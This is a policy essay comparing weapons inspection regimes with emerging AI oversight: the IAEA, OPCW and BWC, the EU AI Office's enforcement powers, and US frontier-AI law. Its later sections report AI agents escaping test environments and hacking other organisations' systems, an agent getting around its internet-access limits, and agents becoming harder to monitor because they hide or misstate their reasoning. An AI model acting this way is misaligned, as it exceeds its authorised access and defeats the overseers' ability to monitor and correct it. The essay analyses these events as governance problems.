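Biologists now buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with known pathogens and toxins, and check who is buying, to keep customers from assembling a dangerous virus. Several large suppliers agreed in 2009 to do this voluntarily. But a supplier that skips screening can charge less, which gives it an advantage much like that of a developer that skips safety tests.

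In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins so that their DNA got past screening software. The team and software makers then improved the programs, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The research improved the software but gave no one the power to make suppliers use it.

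A 2024 US framework required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left laboratories and suppliers unsure what the government required. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty.

The same presidential order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly, until a new policy was in place. The US government had paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017. Under the 2025 order, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. As in 1976, this penalty does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money. The order therefore asked officials to develop a strategy to cover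 those laboratories, and to propose legislation if they lacked the legal authority to do so.

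## International inspection of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Martin Cline went abroad to do a gene therapy experiment that his university had not approved. A treaty can address this problem by setting one standard for nearly every country, but international inspectors can't enter a country without its government's consent, and they can't fine or arrest anyone. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons deal with these limits in different ways.

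| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Who may keep weapons | Five countries | Nobody | Nobody |
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | None |
| What inspectors check | Uranium and plutonium | Destruction of weapons, and chemical plants | Nothing |
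| Where a serious violation goes | UN Security Council | Member states, then the Security Council | UN Security Council |

### The scientists' plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, to plan the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, did most of the work. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. He taught the others the physics and supplied much of the plan's central idea.

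The Acheson-Lilienthal report (1946) rejected a ban on nuclear weapons that relied on inspectors alone. The same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge what each government intended. The report also doubted that good scientists would want to make a career of inspection. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any government found enriching uranium would then be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose.

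Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June and added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks failed. The IAEA, founded in 1957, got much weaker powers, and like the US Atomic Energy Commission it also had to promote nuclear energy. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, concludes that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

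### Counting uranium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the accounts. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If it has only 514 kg, the other 6 kg are "material unaccounted for", which can mean theft or a measurement error. Inspectors take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving material between visits.

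Accounting for nuclear material is less reliable at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth.

Routine inspection covers only what a government declares. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to open any site to inspectors. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspectors did not visit.

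In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol to close this gap. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths to check for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 countries have the Protocol in force, but each government decides whether to accept it.

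### The inspectors Iran keeps out

If the IAEA's board finds a violation, it can cut off technical aid and report the country to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2016 but stopped in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States soon joined the attack and bombed three nuclear sites. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began. It contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as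 enough for a bomb. Iran would probably enrich the uranium further before using it in a bomb.

The IAEA's inspectors left Iran in June 2025. Iran signed an agreement in Cairo that September on letting them return, but *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reported that Iran had not carried it out by late October. A second war began in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but they have had no access to other facilities. In its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the IAEA said it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material, though this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. The agency still does not know the location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the first attack.

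In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. When the Council met on 27 October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Vetoes don't apply to procedural votes, so the meeting went ahead, but either country could veto new sanctions. In November Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026)).

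Iran has accused the IAEA of helping Israel and the United States attack it. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, rejects the accusation. Even if it is false, a government that fears an attack has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret.

### How chemists tested a treaty

Chemists worked on how to inspect for chemical weapons long before governments agreed to a treaty. From the 1970s a Finnish research project developed methods for identifying traces of nerve agents. In the late 1980s several governments held trial inspections at chemical plants to find out whether inspectors could detect weapons work without learning trade or military secrets. Britain also held trials at its own military sites. The treaty's drafters settled on "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment or lock away papers but obliges it to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns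 in another way. American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Each member declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed and make routine visits to civilian plants. The rules are strictest for chemicals such as sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, and looser for those such as phosgene, which factories use in large amounts to make plastics.

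OPCW members can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse and gets as little as twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours.

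No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and it may reveal how the accuser got its information. If the accused government moves the evidence in time, the inspectors' report could make it look innocent when it is guilty. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. The first request will seem more hostile the longer members go without making one.

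By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that its members had declared. This is probably the greatest success of any weapons inspectorate, though the destruction finished eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The OPCW's verification covered only declared weapons. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2017, and the following March someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia and invited the OPCW to take samples in England, but it did not demand an inspection in Russia.

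### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people near Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb it. The government declared 26 sites and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and in 2014 the OPCW reported that the declared weapons were gone. Syrian forces then carried out further attacks with sarin and chlorine.

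Inspectors had the Security Council's permission to visit any site in Syria, but they depended on its government for visas, safety and information. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for several chemical attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. OPCW members voted the next year to let the organisation name attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time any member had received this penalty, according to AP (2026). The suspension did not make the government hand over the rest of its weapons.

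Rebels overthrew that government in December 2024, and the new one has cooperated. A UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in the programme (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The old government had hidden them from inspectors for more than a decade, and it took a change of government to find them. Syria has since destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). A Syrian minister said in November that his government had also given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents (Asharq Al-Awsat, *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد*, 2026).

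### A ban without inspectors

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, argued in the 1960s that it was not in the United States' interest to develop weapons that poorer countries could cheaply copy. He pressed this case on Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and in 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for its members. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the treaty created no inspectorate.

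The Soviet Union helped to draft the ban and then secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible. He could not visit the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

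The security police had seized the hospital records, so Meselson's team used a list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with relatives. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led the interviews. The team mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Two local pathologists had also hidden tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team published the evidence in 1994, fifteen years after the accident.

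Independent research can also clear an accused country. In the 1980s American officials claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies had spread a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Meselson and other scientists showed that samples of the alleged poison were mostly bee droppings.

From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to randomly chosen laboratories, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose secrets about American defences and drug companies' products without catching cheats. The talks ended because support from other governments could not make up for losing the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

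As of 2026 the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Its members set up a working group on compliance and verification in 2022, which the US government welcomed in *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (EIN Presswire). The group has until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, to finish its work. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system.

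### Political will or hard verification?

Biological weapons are harder to inspect than nuclear or chemical ones. A nuclear programme needs uranium and specialised plants, and a chemical arsenal weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes. But a laboratory can grow a large amount of anthrax from one vial, so material accounting can't work. The laboratory can use equipment that also makes vaccines, and it need not keep a stock.

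Biological weapons programmes are hard to detect, but inspections can still find evidence of them. When British and American experts visited Soviet institutes in 1991, they saw chambers for testing germ bombs. UN inspectors in Iraq found that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germ-warfare agents in bulk, and in August that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with them. The UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country only because Iraq had lost a war.

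The two explanations therefore depend on each other. The easier a weapon is to hide, the more access inspectors need, and the less likely governments are to grant it. Researchers can help by finding methods that need less access. For example, samples wiped from surfaces can reveal secret enrichment without inspectors seeing the machines, and managed access made chemical inspections acceptable to companies with trade secrets. But such methods don't help when a government keeps inspectors out altogether, as Iran's has done.

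### Proposals for an international AI body

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent for AI regulation. The four main international efforts of 2026 would all have much weaker powers than the IAEA, at least as their supporters have described them so far.

| | Status | Standards | Checks | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's technology stability board | Not confirmed by early December | Recommendations | Possibly tests of AI models before release | None proposed |
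| Institution in the Finnish–Norwegian call | Governments asked to "explore" it | Yes | "Enable verification", without details | None proposed |
| The EU's global pact | No agreed text | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September | None | None, but a channel for incidents | None |

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, proposed the technology stability board in September. He wants to model it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. That body monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. In June 2026 it issued draft guidelines on AI agents in finance, which Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) describes as non-binding. National regulators can, however, impose its recommendations on banks. A similar board for AI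 would depend on its members having regulators with that power.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a stronger board that would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He did not explain how the board would get access to the models or what would happen if one failed. In December he called for a board "very quickly" but would not confirm that it would exist (Global News, 2026).

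The leaders of Finland and Norway launched their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems pass certain capability levels. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed the call, and that it is not binding and doesn't define those levels. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which published its first short report on the same day, but the panel only assesses evidence.

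European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered in September to work with Canada, Britain and others on AI model evaluation, verification and early warning (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that the EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, after Trump's opponents won both chambers of Congress (cited in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. The election may make a deal easier to discuss, but a formal US treaty would still need the approval of the president and two-thirds of the Senate. Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

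Some objections to an AI slowdown resemble an old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and subjects the rest to inspection. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said that calls for a slowdown came from the leaders in AI, who wanted their competitors to slow down so they could stay ahead.

At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let countries verify what frontier models can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). A government that used AI to develop a biological weapon would already be breaking the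 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so such a ban would add little without the verification systems.

AI combines features of all three kinds of weapon. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which inspectors could find and count much as they count uranium. But they couldn't tell from the chips what the model can do, and a finished model is a file that people can copy, as they can grow more bacteria from a vial. Inspectors would therefore need both access to the models and tests that rival governments trust.

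Any such system would have little to inspect without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Neither country joined the Finnish–Norwegian call. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior officials from both met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety. After a summit that week, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments could use the channel to warn each other about an AI system that had escaped control, but neither has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

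## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union can set conditions for AI companies that want to sell in its market, even though the United States and China do not let foreign inspectors into their data centres. It does this mainly through the 2024 AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which other companies use to build products. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the developers of these models. By early December it had sent many requests for information and was reportedly preparing its first formal proceedings.

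### What the Act requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act is stricter about models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must address dangers including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

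Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. The developer judges its own model, much as American carmakers certify their own cars, and can release it without prior approval. The AI Office can check afterwards. Unlike a car standard, however, the AI Act does not specify which tests a model has to pass.

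### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, turns these broad duties into steps that a company can document. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security covers those with systemic risk.

| Duty in the Act | What a signatory does | What an official can check |
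| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then compares the model with those limits before release | Whether the company's report on the model matches its own limits |
| Test the model | Runs its own tests and normally brings in independent evaluators | What access the evaluators had and what they found |
| Report serious incidents | Sends a first report by a deadline, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The dates |
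| Protect the model | Chooses security measures against theft by outsiders and insiders | Whether the measures are in place |

The Code's weak point, shown in the first row, is that the company sets its own limits. It can more easily defend keeping a lax limit than missing a strict one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

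Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because officials know less about what they do. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing makes a company's dealings with the AI Office more predictable, but does not protect the company from an investigation.

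### From a question to a recall

The table follows the European Commission's online text of the Act, mainly *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Step | Article | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 90 | The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns the AI Office about a possible systemic risk |
| Information request | 91 | The Commission demands documents or answers by a deadline |
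| Model evaluation | 92 | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission test the model |
| Corrective measures | 93 | The Commission requests that the developer meet its obligations, or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | The Commission requests that the developer limit the model's availability or take it off the market |
| Fine | 101 | The developer pays up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

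The Commission can skip some steps. For example, it can fine a company for a misleading answer without testing its model. But before the AI Office evaluates a model to check whether the developer complies, it must find that the information it has is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand that a developer give evaluators the model's weights, access to the systems that host it, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

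The Commission chooses any outside experts and checks their ties to AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. The developer may object to an expert but does not take part in the selection. This arrangement addresses much of the problem in Gujarat, where factories picked and paid their own pollution auditors.

In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. This is the AI Office's closest equivalent to the FDA's power to refuse a drug, but the burden of proof is on the regulator, because a model can go on sale unless the Commission finds a reason to stop it.

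Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court.

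### Would the maximum fine deter?

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €1.2 billion, which is about eleven days' sales. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Whether a fine of €1.2 billion deters a violation depends on how much the company gains from it and on the chance that the Commission detects and punishes it. The table shows the chance at which the expected penalty equals the gain. The last column assumes that the Commission imposes a quarter of the maximum fine.

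| Gain from the violation | With a fine of €1.2 billion | With a fine of €300 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €30 million | 2.5% | 10% |
| €120 million | 10% | 40% |
| €300 million | 25% | 100% |
| €1.2 billion | 100% | Impossible |

The last column may be closer to what a company would expect, because the law requires fines to be proportionate. On those figures, if skipping a round of tests let a company release a model a month early and earn an extra €300 million, even a fine that was certain to be imposed would only cancel the gain.

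The Act also bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be much lower than current turnover because leading AI companies have grown so fast. If the company's turnover doubled to €80 billion, the same €1.2 billion would be only 1.5% of its current turnover.

Losing the European market could cost the company much more. If a quarter of its €40 billion in annual sales came from the EU, a ban on all its models there would cost it €1.2 billion in sales within 44 days. However, a ban would also take the models away from European businesses that rely on them, so the Commission might be reluctant to use this power except in a serious case.

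### What the Commission has done so far

Before August 2026, EU officials could test an unreleased or restricted model only if its developer agreed. That spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with strong hacking abilities. Officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*).

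That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and divides them into two groups. More than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data got questions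 about copyright. The other requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security.

The security questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*). These questions concern what a company does in practice, which a written safety policy may not describe.

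In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed at a summit in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had judged the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient.

The Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it had asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

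Monitoring AI agents depends on unsettled research. Developers often monitor an agent by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts. This check becomes less reliable if a newer model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, or writes down something other than its actual reasons. The AI Office can order a company to monitor its agents, but the company can use only the methods that researchers have found so far.

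On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Any proceedings over these incidents will probably raise the question of when the Act begins to apply. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover the incidents. A Commission official answered that the Office won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources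 suggested that the escapes could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Under the official's answer, the AI Office could act after an escape but could not require safer tests beforehand. American drug law had a similar gap until Congress tightened the rules for trials after the thalidomide case. The AI Act could likewise require separate precautions for dangerous tests, but the EU might have to amend it. If the Commission brings a case before any amendment, the Court of Justice may decide what the current text covers.

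### A small team and the companies' own word

The safety team responsible for the most capable models had 36 people a few days before the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official told Soares that this team had 38 people, the regulation and compliance team had another 34, and the whole AI Office had 145. The safety team is about as large as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification unit.

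The number of staff the Office needs depends on how much it checks for itself. If a thorough evaluation takes six people three months, half of a 36-person team could evaluate twelve models a year by doing nothing else. This might cover the main releases of a few leading companies, but not every update, and the other half would have to handle all the reports, incidents and legal cases. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office's new enforcement work. Assigning them all to the safety team would roughly double its size, but in July the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

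The AI Office may be unable to fill all the posts it has money for, because EU staff rules set pay by grade and it can't simply match an offer from an AI company. The European Commission has invited outside organisations to bid for technical work, including the evaluation of AI agents, and the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Contractors can run many of the tests, but the Office needs enough experts of its own to judge whether the results are right.

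Until it can test more models, the Office has to rely mostly on what companies tell it. In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, warned EU leaders about this in an open letter. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, was among those who joined the letter.

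Even an honest company may give an incomplete account. Virkkunen said that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it can examine advanced models without relying on developers' statements (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

### Early fines or dialogue

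Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them with "confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Companies don't yet know how likely the Commission is to punish a violation, and its first cases will shape their estimates, so one early fine could deter many later violations. Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies that build the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

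The Commission told Soares that it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. There is a practical case for this, because a team of 36 cannot fight several large companies in court at once and needs their engineers to explain how their systems work. A company may fix a dangerous practice within weeks if the Office points it out, whereas a dispute over a fine could take years in court. Dialogue can also lead to firm obligations, because Article 93 allows the Commission to make a company's commitments legally binding.

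Dialogue between the Office and companies works better when both know that the Office will punish companies that mislead it. The strongest candidates for early fines are therefore companies that withhold information or give false answers. The Office can fine them without agreement on how dangerous a model is, and the fines protect the reliability of the reports it depends on. A fine for a weak safety test would be harder to defend while experts still disagree about what a good test is.

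The US government may object to any of these fines. In July, after the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". He has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so even a neutral regulator would investigate mainly American companies. The number of American defendants is therefore not good evidence of bias, although bias remains possible. Trump's threat could weaken enforcement, because a company might expect the Commission to hold back to avoid a trade dispute.

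Political attention may also distort what the Office investigates. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were then mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that future models could help people develop biological weapons (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Touzet also suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting other dangers just because no "warning shot" has drawn attention to them.

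Less dramatic harms could be even easier to neglect. The Act counts harmful manipulation among the systemic risks, and Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. A company will usually notice and complain if an agent attacks its computers, but people may never realise that a chatbot has gradually changed their opinions, so the Office would have to look for such effects itself. It now has tools for whistleblowers and others to report problems, and the Scientific Panel can alert it to a risk before it causes harm.

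## AI safety law in the United States

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models. The EU's AI Office can already fine American developers for breaking European rules, but in the United States the main constraints on them are their own promises, a voluntary accord with the White House, and new laws in three states. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers, including the power to order a model shut down. President Trump says existing law is adequate, and he could veto any bill.

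### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Developers have most reason to cut corners in a close race, so the promise no longer applies when it would matter most. There is a serious defence of the change, though, because in the earlier example of a careful and a less careful developer, the careful one made disaster more likely when it alone took time to test.

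After its agents broke into another company's computers in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

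These decisions probably cost OpenAI money, and no legislature could have acted so quickly. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had escaped, and it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the calls two days later. In a letter to Senate leaders that week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

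### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord contains no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. It leaves open whether governments should later write the four layers into law.

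In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan applies a model of three competing developers to the accord. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. More capability research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share.

Each developer will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

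Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers (3) and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%). The sensitivity κ (0.075) measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π (0.5) is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term, the incentive to win the prize, is 7.5%, so the total is about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three developers, nobody could get ahead by speeding up, and they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

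| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One almost stops, and its rivals respond | 35% (each rival) | 57% |
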